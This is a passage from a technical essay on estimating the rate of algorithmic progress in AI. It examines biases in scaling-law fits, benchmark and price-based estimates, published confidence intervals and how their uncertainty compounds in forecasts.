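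Benchmark scores that increasingly overstate capability also bias the estimated rate. The researchers compared scores on benchmarks for which leading developers publish results with scores on other benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. If an advantage of this size built up over one year, it would double the estimated annual factor. If it built up over two years, the factor would rise by about 40%.

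Missing scores can cause a bias in the other direction. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* discusses an index based on the same method. In it, Epoch AI says that it prioritizes testing the most capable models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. A small model that matched an old capability with very little compute may therefore be missing from the data. Compute figures are also scarcer for closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. If the first model to reach a level has no compute estimate, the line has to start later, with a model that may have used more or less compute.

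### A Bayesian version of the capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a continuously updated version of the capability score with more convenient units. Epoch AI describes it as a single scale of general capability, in which a logistic curve for each benchmark converts an index value into an expected score. The researcher Alexander Barry has built a Bayesian version of the index.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a single value for each capability, difficulty and slope. Its L2 penalty, which grows with the square of each coefficient, has the same effect as a normal prior, but the fit reports only the most probable combination of values. A Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible combinations of these values, and the spread of a model's capability across them gives a credible interval for that capability.

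A Bayesian interval is a clear improvement on the paper's own error bars because it corresponds to a stated probability. The paper's error bars show only how far a model's capability estimate could move before the fitting error rose by 5%. The Bayesian interval is wider for a model with only a few scores or with scores close to 0% or 100%, and it depends more on the prior in those cases.

The full combinations also preserve the correlations between errors. If a benchmark is harder than the fit assumes, the fit underestimates the capabilities of all the models tested on it. If two models' capability estimates each have a standard error of 0.10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.063, compared with 0.141 if the errors were independent. With k at 0.168, the 95% uncertainty in the models' relative efficiency is a factor of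 2.1 in either direction. Using only the separate intervals and treating the errors as independent would give a factor of 5.2.

To carry this uncertainty into a rate of algorithmic progress, an analyst would repeat the whole calculation, including the choice of record-setting models and the estimate of k, for each plausible combination. The spread of the resulting rates would then include the uncertainty in the scores. It would not include errors in training compute unless the statistical model also had a distribution for those errors, and the estimate of k would still depend on a few families. Repeating the selection of record-setting models also wouldn't remove its bias toward lucky scores. It would be better to estimate capability, compute and progress in a single statistical model that uses every system, not just those that set records.

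## Errors that resampling cannot reveal

The error in an estimated rate of progress has two parts:

estimate − true rate = (estimate − limit) + (limit − true rate)

The error in an estimated rate of progress is the sum of sampling error and bias. Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the value that the procedure would approach with unlimited records of the same kind. Bias is the difference between that value and the true rate. The spread of refits to resampled records doesn't show how large the bias is, because every refit applies the same formula to records with the same faults.

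When an estimate is biased, more data can make its confidence interval less likely to contain the true rate. If the bias equals one standard error, a 95% interval contains the true rate 83% of the time. Four times as many independent models would halve the standard error and leave the bias unchanged, so coverage would fall to 48%. With sixteen times as many models, coverage would fall to 2%.

Programming mistakes have the same effect. Anson Ho writes in a note to the 2026 essay for Epoch AI that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code for the 2024 language-model study. Fixing it didn't change the results much, but resampling could not have exposed it, because the same code processed every resample. Pooling several specifications helps only if they differ in the faulty assumption, and the 14 pooled structures share most of the assumptions below.

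### Equal efficiency at every laboratory

The augmented scaling law assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms on any given date. If differences in algorithm quality were unrelated to how much compute or data each laboratory used, they would only add noise. Whitfill argues that they probably are related, because developers decide how far to scale up after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments.

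Whitfill's derivation is for training data, but the same algebra works for compute. Suppose the true law is:

ln L = constant − k ln C − k g Y − k ε

Here k is the scaling exponent, g is the growth rate of efficiency, and ε is a laboratory's efficiency relative to the average for that date, on a logarithmic scale. The fitted law has no ε. Let s be the yearly growth of ln C, and suppose that, among models from the same date, 1% more compute goes with algorithms that are q% more efficient. With many records, the fit approaches:

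fitted k = k (1 + q)

fitted g = (g − q s) / (1 + q)

The table applies these formulas to a true halving time of 8 months, with compute budgets that double every six months.

| q | Efficiency of a laboratory with ten times the compute | Fitted halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times the others' | 36 months |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 13.1 months |
| 0 | the same | 8.0 months |
| −0.2 | 0.63 times | 5.1 months |
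| −0.5 | 0.32 times | 2.4 months |

When q is positive, the models with the most compute have lower losses for two reasons, and the fit attributes the effects of both to compute. It therefore overestimates how much the growth of compute contributed to progress and underestimates the contribution of algorithms. Even a fairly weak relationship matters, since varying q between −0.2 and 0.2 moves the estimate across nearly all of the preprint's 5-to-14-month interval.

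The sign of q is uncertain. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make progress look too slow. But a company with excellent algorithms may be able to release the leading model without scaling up much, which would make progress look too fast.

Whitfill also ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates from the language-model records. In the simulation, the true efficiency of data use grew by 0.45 a year on the logarithmic scale, half the preprint's estimate of 0.90. When laboratories' efficiency had a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of dataset size, the fitted rate was 0.165. With a correlation of −0.5 it was 0.93, so selection of this strength could produce an estimate close to the preprint's even if the true rate were half as large. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend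 on an assumption about how much laboratories differ.

Ho accepts the criticism in his Epoch AI essay, where he calls the assumption of equal software quality "clearly false" and says that true growth might be up to nine times slower than his estimate. The factor of nine is the ratio between the scaling exponents for data in experiments and in the records.

However, the factor of nine assumes that only the exponent is wrong, while in Whitfill's formulas the same selection also biases the yearly coefficient. If selection explained the whole difference between the exponents, q would be 0.04 / 0.37 − 1 = −0.89. In the simplified law with only a data term, the true yearly coefficient would then be:

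β_year = 0.036 − 0.33 s

where s is now the yearly growth of ln D. This is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster. Selection therefore can't explain the whole difference unless algorithms got worse. Other causes must account for much of it, such as the limited range of compute in the records. The factor of nine shows that the bias could be serious, but dividing the published rate by nine wouldn't correct it.

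Whitfill proposes experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Another option is to find events that changed laboratories' compute without affecting the quality of their algorithms.

### Savings that do not depend on scale

The preferred law also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues give a counterexample in their preprint. They calculate that following DeepMind's 2022 advice on balancing model size and data, instead of the earlier advice known as Kaplan scaling, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for one the size of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022.

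Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. They first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Compared with older alternatives, a newer activation function cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, rotary position encodings by 1.44, and the AdamW optimizer by 1.67. Normalizing the signal before each block of the network instead of after it cut compute by a factor of 1.87, while changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

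Multiplying these savings overstates their joint effect. Replacing four components at once raised the compute needed only 1.33-fold, although the separate results predicted 3.55-fold. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced compute 7.9-fold instead of the predicted 21.7-fold. At small scale, the ablations therefore account for less than a 10-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues extrapolated.

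The second set of experiments may explain the gap, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, it grew from 6.3-fold at about 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The revised figures, given earlier, are 7.9-fold and 29-fold. The transformer's reducible loss falls as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067), so the advantage keeps growing if both trends continue.

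Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the budgets of leading models. The first version gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. The revised version gives 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, made up of:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with a transformer that follows Kaplan scaling
- 3.7-fold from switching to DeepMind's balance of size and data
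- about 2.6-fold from changes whose benefit they treat as independent of scale

Part of the fall between versions comes from the smaller final budget. The estimated annual factor fell only from 2.23 to 2.1, which lengthens the halving time from about 10 months to 11.

Gundlach and colleagues report a remaining 6.5-fold gap between their total and the 22,000-fold estimate. But their total covers 2012 to 2023, while the estimate covers only 2014 to 2023. If the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 months, eleven years of progress would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, so the gap over the same period is about 28-fold.

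These experiments also show that a narrow interval does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The 95% intervals for the fitted exponents are at most ±0.001. Yet changing the difference between the two exponents by 25%, or about 0.0065, moves the total gain from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues expect the main errors to come from their choice of training settings, datasets and irreducible loss. They found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings could reduce the transformer's growing advantage.

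Ho finds the results persuasive but not decisive, mainly because the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the result at 10^23 requires extrapolating about five orders of magnitude. The transformer's advantage could grow at a different rate over that range. He also objects that the paper takes its estimate for better data from other studies and leaves out post-training. He adds that scale-dependent gains can't easily explain why capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute.

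### Progress that comes from larger budgets

If an algorithm's benefit grows with compute, defining algorithmic progress as the compute saved at fixed performance no longer gives a single rate. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. As compute budgets grow, these models' advantage over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, which means no progress relative to that baseline.

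*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimates to a method economists use to measure technological progress, which attributes to technology any growth in output that labor and capital don't explain. The paper gives an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Dividing capability by compute gives the apparent quality of algorithms, min(A, T). As long as T stays below A, quadrupling compute quadruples this apparent quality even though A hasn't changed.

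In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes concludes that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact of this kind. He imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the scale of their models. If the transformer's advantage grew tenfold by 2025, an analyst comparing the models with LSTMs would report annual progress of about 39% since the switch. Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, probably total less than tenfold.

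Fitting one exponent to both LSTMs and transformers would cause some bias, even if the records contain many transformers from different years with different amounts of compute. A commenter objected that such records should let a statistical fit show that later transformers were no better, which is right for a fit to transformers alone. Suppose the fitted exponent is 0.080, halfway between those of the LSTM and the transformer, and compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The logarithm of the transformers' reducible loss falls by 0.131 a year. The fit attributes 0.113 of this to compute and the remaining 0.018 to algorithmic progress, at a rate of 0.018 / 0.080 = 0.23 a year, or a halving time of about 36 months.

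This false progress is much slower than a halving every 8 months, so Byrnes's "mostly" can be right only if the fitted exponent is much lower or there are other errors as well. One of the pooled structures also gives transformers separate exponents, and in the published version it predicts losses better than the preferred law does. But the interval for the preferred law does not account for this bias.

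The error matters most for someone with a fixed budget. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. It gives a gain of 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. The halving times are about 7 and 13 months, respectively. The article also cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with scale, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2-fold gain, so they may have underestimated the role of scale.

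Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem in both versions of their study. They say that their records contain no gain of even 10,000-fold, and that they have no compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match much larger ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates progress from capability scores, also reports that there is too little data on models with widely different amounts of compute to test whether progress depends on scale.

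### A constant rate

When Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, only one of the five dates they tried, the start of 2017, gave a large difference between the rates before and after it. This is weak evidence of a speedup, because few of the records are from before 2017, which makes the earlier rate very uncertain, and trying five dates makes it more likely that one would show a large difference by chance. The transformer also appeared in 2017, and a single jump in efficiency can look like a lasting change in the rate, especially in a short series.

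The lack of a clear difference at the other dates doesn't show that the rate was constant. A rough calculation shows that the test could miss a large change. The preprint's 95% interval of 0.84 to 2.67 halvings a year corresponds to a standard error of about 0.47. Splitting evenly spread records into two equal periods would leave each with half the models and half the range of dates. The standard error of each period's rate would then be about 2.8 times larger, or 1.3, and the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be about 1.9.

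If the true rate doubled from one halving a year to two, a test at the 5% level would detect the change only about 8% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the rate would have to change by more than five halvings a year. The real test may have somewhat more power because both periods share the same scaling exponents, but the shortage of early models reduces its power.

In this example, the halving time starts at 12 months and ends at 6. The average rate over the two periods is 1.5 halvings a year, or a halving time of 8 months. An interval around that average could be accurate for the full span and still misstate the latest rate.

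Ho and colleagues use the test to argue that progress did not slow after the transformer, since the estimated rate rose slightly after 2018. But the test has too little power to rule out a moderate slowdown.

### Comparable tests

A fall in perplexity measures progress only if researchers test old and new models in the same way. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues list several differences in testing and training and give examples of how much each can matter. The last column of the table converts these effects into years of progress, using the study's estimate that better algorithms lower perplexity by 10% a year.

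| Difference | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into smaller pieces | about 30% lower | 3.4 years |
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data | 32% lower | 3.7 years |
| Undoing formatting changes in WikiText-103 | about 10% lower | 1 year |
| Moving through the test in larger steps | up to about 10% higher | −0.9 years |

The last row concerns texts that are too long for a model to read at once. The tester moves a window along the text, and with large steps the model has to predict many tokens with little preceding text. Larger models were more often tested with large steps because these require less computation, so this difference probably makes recent progress look slightly too slow. The errors in the other rows could make it look too fast if they became more common over time.

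Changes in testing probably can't explain all the progress, but a single 30% shift that affected all the later models would account for nearly a third of the total fall over eleven years. Ho and colleagues have direct evidence that tokenization has only a small effect. Most models tested on the same benchmark use vocabularies of similar size, and in the preprint, adding a term for vocabulary size changed the median halving time only from 8.4 to 8.0 months.

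Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use, is a more serious problem because it grew steadily. Ho and colleagues combined published measurements of its effect on loss with rough figures for its growth. They found that longer contexts could have reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. If their estimate of progress includes this whole effect, removing it and keeping the scaling exponents fixed would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to between 9.3 and 21 months.

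Whether to remove the effect of context length depends on the definition of progress. Ho and colleagues regard longer contexts as largely a result of better algorithms, since many innovations were designed to make them practical. But the same trained model can get a lower loss because the tester gives it more text. The records don't separate these causes, and the preferred law contains no term for context length.

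Capability scores can also rise faster than usefulness on other tasks if developers train on material that resembles the benchmarks. Ho thinks this should make readers only slightly more skeptical of estimates of fast progress, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

### Which models reach the records

The records leave out many models that researchers trained. For papers with ten or more models, Ho and colleagues kept only some, giving priority to those with the lowest perplexity in their category. Choosing the best results biases the trend only if the advantage from choosing changes over time, as it would if later researchers tried more variants. If variants differ only by chance, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 better. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in loss, going from two variants to ten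 would look like almost half a year of progress.

Selective publication can also create the relationship between compute and efficiency that Whitfill describes. Suppose researchers publish a small model only when it does surprisingly well, but publish large models more readily. Among published models from the same year, those with less compute would then tend to have better algorithms. This would make q negative and the estimated rate too high.

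A reply in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion of the image-classifier study, describes a bias in the other direction. Researchers have little reason to make the newest methods work well on small budgets, and techniques for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down. Small models therefore perform worse than they could, so the fit overestimates the importance of compute and data. The reply suggests that models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help separate the effects of resources and date. This would work only if researchers had tuned those models properly.

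Missing information excludes still more models. If a company publishes a model's loss but not its size, researchers can't use the model in the calculation. The estimated rate would be too low if the companies with the best algorithms became more secretive over time. Post-training is especially hard to include because companies publish little about how much compute it uses.

Filling in missing model sizes also introduces errors. When a paper didn't state a model's size but followed a known design, Ho and colleagues used the size of the earlier model. Each bootstrap refit treats this substitute as exact. Random errors in size tend to make the scaling exponent too small, which usually makes progress look too fast. A better method would draw several plausible sizes for each such model and repeat the whole calculation with each set of sizes.

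### Better algorithms or better data

An improvement in the quality of training data has the same effect in the augmented scaling law as an algorithm that learns more from each token. The growth of effective data is the sum of the two:

g_D = g_quality + g_use

The preprint's estimate of g_D is 0.90 a year. This could be 0.80 from better data and 0.10 from better use of it, or the other way round. Both splits give the same predicted loss for every model, so they fit the original records and every resample equally well. The confidence interval therefore applies only to the sum. An interval for either part would require information from outside the records, such as measurements of data quality or experiments that change the data and the algorithms separately.

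*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment of this kind. It trained model designs ranging from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2 on datasets ranging from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, to the larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. Training old designs on new data, and new designs on old data, separates the contribution of the algorithms from that of the data. According to the article, a naive interpretation would be that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data.

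The right division probably depends on how researchers measure performance. Byrnes argues that better data improves scores on reasoning and knowledge tests much more than it improves perplexity on a fixed text. That is plausible, although the Wikipedia result in the table above shows that a closer match between training and test data can lower perplexity a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, with a claimed 10-fold gain for the newest dataset.

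Ho now thinks that better data explains much of the measured progress. He gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and used about 3% of the compute, not counting BERT's own training. The 2024 study excludes models trained this way, so such data should contribute more to estimates from recent capability scores than to the 8-month halving time. Data's share of progress may also change with scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training data helps small models but becomes less useful as compute grows, until not filtering works best.

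## Comparing published intervals and using them in forecasts

Published central estimates of algorithmic progress run from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because the studies measure different things. The table converts the main estimates to annual factors. All but one concern training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses falling prices to estimate how quickly inference, or running a trained model, is becoming more efficient.

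| Estimate | Quantity | Data period | Annual factor | Interval | Kind of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | none reported | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute, image classifiers | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95%) | Bootstrap |
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Pre-training compute, language models | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 5.3 (95%) | Bootstrap, one scaling law |
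| Ho and colleagues, published | Pre-training compute, language models | 2012–2023 | 3.0 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) | Bootstrap, 14 scaling laws pooled |
| Gundlach and colleagues, training experiments, revised version | Pre-training compute at the largest budgets | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 (no level) | Sensitivity to one exponent gap |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Training compute for a given task length | up to 2025 | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95%) | Statistical model |
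| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a capability score | up to 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 (no overall level) | Three regression intervals combined |
| MIRI, median | Training compute to catch up | 2023–2025 | 16 | 2 to 30,000 (no level) | Spread across thresholds |
| MIRI, forecast | Training compute to catch up, next year | not applicable | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | Judgment |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference cost without hardware gains | April 2024–November 2025 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) | Regression |
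| Anson Ho's 2026 review | All training compute | recent years | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | Judgment |

The intervals for Erdil and Besiroglu and for Ho and colleagues were converted from rounded halving times. Rounding matters most for the shortest halving times. The lower end of the published version's halving-time interval is 1.7 months before rounding, which would give 130-fold a year instead of 64-fold. Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI lists slightly different figures for two other studies. For the training experiments, it gives 2.23-fold, which comes from the first version of that paper. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it gives a range of 2 to 50, though the paper reports 1 to 50.

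The widths of the intervals reflect the methods as much as the data. The narrowest range, 1.8 to 2.6, comes from varying only the difference between two scaling exponents. The interval from 1.5 to 64 is wide largely because it pools many scaling laws. Ranking the studies by precision would therefore favor those that tested the fewest assumptions.

### Inferring efficiency from prices

*The Price of Progress* estimates algorithmic progress in six steps:

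1. Collect each model's lowest prices per token from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models.
2. Multiply the prices by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark, to get the cost of running the whole test.
3. Keep only the models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost.
4. Fit a regression of cost on score and date.
5. Repeat the fit for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware.
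6. Divide the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware.

The regression is:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ t

where t is the date in years. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, this factor is 4.6, with a 90% interval of 2.2 to 9.6. Dividing by 1.43 for hardware gives 3.2, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.8. A mathematics benchmark gives a similar result of 3.3, with an interval of 1.4 to 7.9.

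The paper divides the estimate and both ends of the interval by 1.43, as if the hardware trend were known exactly. It gets this number by assuming that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but according to the title of the source it cites, performance per dollar rises by around 30%. That would mean dividing by 1.3, which gives an estimate of 3.5 instead of 3.2. Uncertainty about the divisor matters little, since a standard error of 10% would widen the interval by only about 2% on a logarithmic scale.

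The choice of models matters far more. The hardware-adjusted factor for GPQA Diamond falls from 3.2 to 0.85, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.7, when all open-weight models are included instead of only those on the price-performance frontier. This estimate shows no progress. The paper defends using only frontier models because buyers choose the cheapest model for a given performance, while many developers optimize for other goals, such as speed. That is reasonable, but selecting these models, like selecting other record-setting models, tilts the estimate toward falling prices. The paper also leaves out price increases, which it attributes mostly to cheap providers dropping old models.

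The interval is probably also too narrow, because the regression treats errors as independent even though a model appears more than once if its price changes. The full GPQA Diamond dataset has 138 prices for 93 models. The rate also varies with the score. Among open and closed models together, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest, before the hardware adjustment.

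Other price studies give higher figures because they measure something broader. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. That fall partly reflects cheaper hardware and any cuts in profit margins.

### Training, inference and catching up

Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the 7½-month halving time from *The Price of Progress* concerns inference, although it seems to confirm other estimates of 6 and 8 months. Training and inference efficiency can move in opposite directions, because a developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model by making it smaller and training it for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes about 10 to 100 times more training compute.

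Byrnes attributes most of the inference trend to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that distillation should give only a one-time improvement. Byrnes replied that small models of a given size keep improving as the larger models they learn from improve, and the commenter accepted this. If Byrnes is right, the inference trend depends partly on developers continuing to train better large models.

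In the 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho notes that distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach an existing capability without letting the largest training runs reach a new one. A catch-up rate is therefore suitable for predicting when smaller developers will match today's best models, but not how fast the best models will improve.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for algorithmic progress. The two figures are central estimates of different quantities, not the ends of a confidence interval. Suppose a government monitors training runs above 10^25 FLOP. To cover models of the same capability three years later, it would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 3-fold a year, or 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP at 60-fold. The relevant quantity here is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability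 falls. MIRI's median estimate of 16-fold a year gives a threshold of 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

Some of the disagreement may come from post-training, which the 2024 language-model study leaves out. Evidence on how fast post-training is improving is limited. Ho's review lists an informal estimate of 3-fold a year from the AI company Anthropic, which gave no reasoning. It also lists a one-time gain of roughly 10-fold from early reasoning models. If pre-training and post-training each became three times more efficient every year and the gains multiplied, the total would be 9-fold a year. Estimates of 3-fold and 10-fold a year therefore need not conflict if only the larger one includes post-training.

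### Overlapping intervals and shared data

Two estimates can have overlapping intervals and still differ significantly. Suppose one study finds a factor of 3, with a 95% interval of 2 to 4.5, and an independent study finds 6, with an interval of 4 to 9. The intervals overlap between 4 and 4.5. On a natural logarithmic scale, each estimate has a standard error of 0.21, so their difference has a standard error of √2 × 0.21 = 0.29. The estimates differ by ln 2, or 0.69, which is 2.4 standard errors. If the two studies measured the same quantity without bias, a gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time.

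A wide confidence interval can include another study's estimate even when the two estimates lead to very different forecasts. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu call their 9-month halving time consistent with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, because their interval extends to 25 months. Over ten years, though, a 9-month halving time implies a gain of about 10,000-fold, and a 16-month halving time implies about 180-fold. The overlap means only that the data can't rule out the slower rate.

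Averaging several estimates reduces error only to the extent that their errors are independent. If K estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

The average of four independent estimates has half the standard error of a single estimate. If the estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 79% of that of a single estimate, and adding more equally correlated estimates cannot reduce it below about 71%.

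The published estimates share data, methods and authors. The two versions of the 2024 language-model study use largely the same records, so they can't count as two results. MIRI takes most of its compute estimates from Epoch AI, whose researchers worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and *The Price of Progress* uses Epoch AI's benchmark data. Apparently separate expert opinion may not be independent either. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has cited a rate of 1.68-fold a year from a 2020 paper by his team, which is equivalent to Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months.

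New studies can't easily avoid this overlap because the necessary data are scarce. Of the 62 AI systems that Costa (2026) examined in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a task-length measurement from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. None of the closed models in the sample that were released in 2026 had a training compute estimate.

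Tadepalli's forecast shows how pooling estimates can hide disagreement between them. It gives half the weight to the inference estimate of 3.2-fold a year, and a sixth each to the language-model preprint, the image-classifier study and a rate of 1.09-fold from Gundlach and colleagues' training experiments. The 1.09-fold rate counts only improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. The pooled estimate is 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 7.5, which excludes the 1.09-fold rate. Tadepalli calculates the width of the pooled distribution by averaging the widths of the individual estimates, so the differences between the estimates don't widen the range. Sampling from the four studies in proportion to their weights would give a range of about 1.07 to 12.

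### Ho's judgment of 10-fold a year

Ho reviews pre-training estimates and finds error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho attributes this spread mainly to a shortage of good data, but still thinks progress of "several times per year" is likely because different methods all give fast rates. The small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a test of general knowledge. Ho converts this improvement to progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, which supports that estimate.

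The review gives a best guess of 10-fold for all training, including post-training, with an 80% credible interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This judgment can allow for missing post-training data, differences between laboratories and overfitting to benchmarks, which a bootstrap does not measure. The interval also directly gives the probability that the rate lies within a range, which forecasters need.

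Testing whether judgments like Ho's are well calibrated would require comparing many of them with the true answers, and nobody can observe the true rate of algorithmic progress directly. Ho made the judgment after reading these studies and was the lead author of two of them, so averaging the interval with their results would count the same data twice.

The interval also leaves the rest of the distribution unspecified. The values 2, 10 and 50 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster might fit a normal distribution to their logarithms. This fit would give two figures that Ho does not state: a 95% range of 0.85 to 117 and a 3% chance that efficiency is getting worse.

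GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If the best guess of 10-fold annual progress held for that whole period, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in algorithms alone produced such a large gain, but allows that progress may have accelerated recently, in which case the 10-fold rate wouldn't apply to all six years.

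### How the width compounds

If a halving time of T months continues for t years, the total gain is a factor of 2^(12t / T). The table applies this formula to the endpoints of the two headline intervals from the 2024 study.

| Halving time | Gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64 | 4,100 | 1.1 billion | 1.7 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 28 | 4,100 | 4.2 years |
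| 8 months | 2.8 | 8 | 180 | 6.6 years |
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 20 | 11.6 years |
| 22 months | 1.5 | 2.1 | 7 | 18.3 years |

After one year, the gains projected from the two ends of the preprint's interval differ by a factor of 3. After five years, they differ by a factor of 210, and those from the published interval differ by a factor of about 160 million. The uncertainty looks less extreme when expressed as the time needed for a given gain. The time to a 1,000-fold gain is proportional to the halving time, so its range is proportionally no wider than the original interval, at 4 to 12 years for the preprint and 2 to 18 years for the published version.

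Most forecasts also include growth in hardware and spending. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and investment 2.5-fold, or 3.75-fold together. With algorithmic progress included, it assumes that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year, which implies an algorithmic factor of 2.7. At 10-fold a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes three years. Replacing the factor of 2.7 with the preprint's interval gives a range of 2.3 to 3.6 years, and using the published interval gives 1.3 to 4.1 years.

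Multiplying these factors is valid only if no improvement appears in two of them. In an example from Byrnes, a company buys more chips, and its training runs go from using 60% of the chips' capacity to using 40%. Its engineers then restore the 60%. A forecaster who counts this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute, counts part of the improvement twice.

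Errors in the separate factors can also cancel. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that loss falls by 6% a year and compute doubles every six months. A scaling exponent of 0.020 then gives a halving time of 5.2 months, and an exponent of 0.030 gives 13.6 months. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, the forecast is a 6% yearly fall in loss with either exponent. If compute stops growing, the forecast is a yearly fall of 3.2% with an exponent of 0.020 and 1.8% with 0.030. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore matters most in forecasts where compute growth departs from its past trend.

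### Intervals in forecasting models

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, from 2023, estimates when developers will have enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Each simulation draws a compute requirement and projects spending, hardware and algorithms until effective compute exceeds it. The algorithmic part is:

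r = R × M

A(t) = L × (1 − exp(−10^(r(t − 2022)) / L))

A(t) is the efficiency gain by year t, R is the historical rate in orders of magnitude a year, and M adjusts R for the difference between image classifiers and potentially transformative models. L is an upper limit on the total gain. The gain grows exponentially while it is far below L, then levels off.

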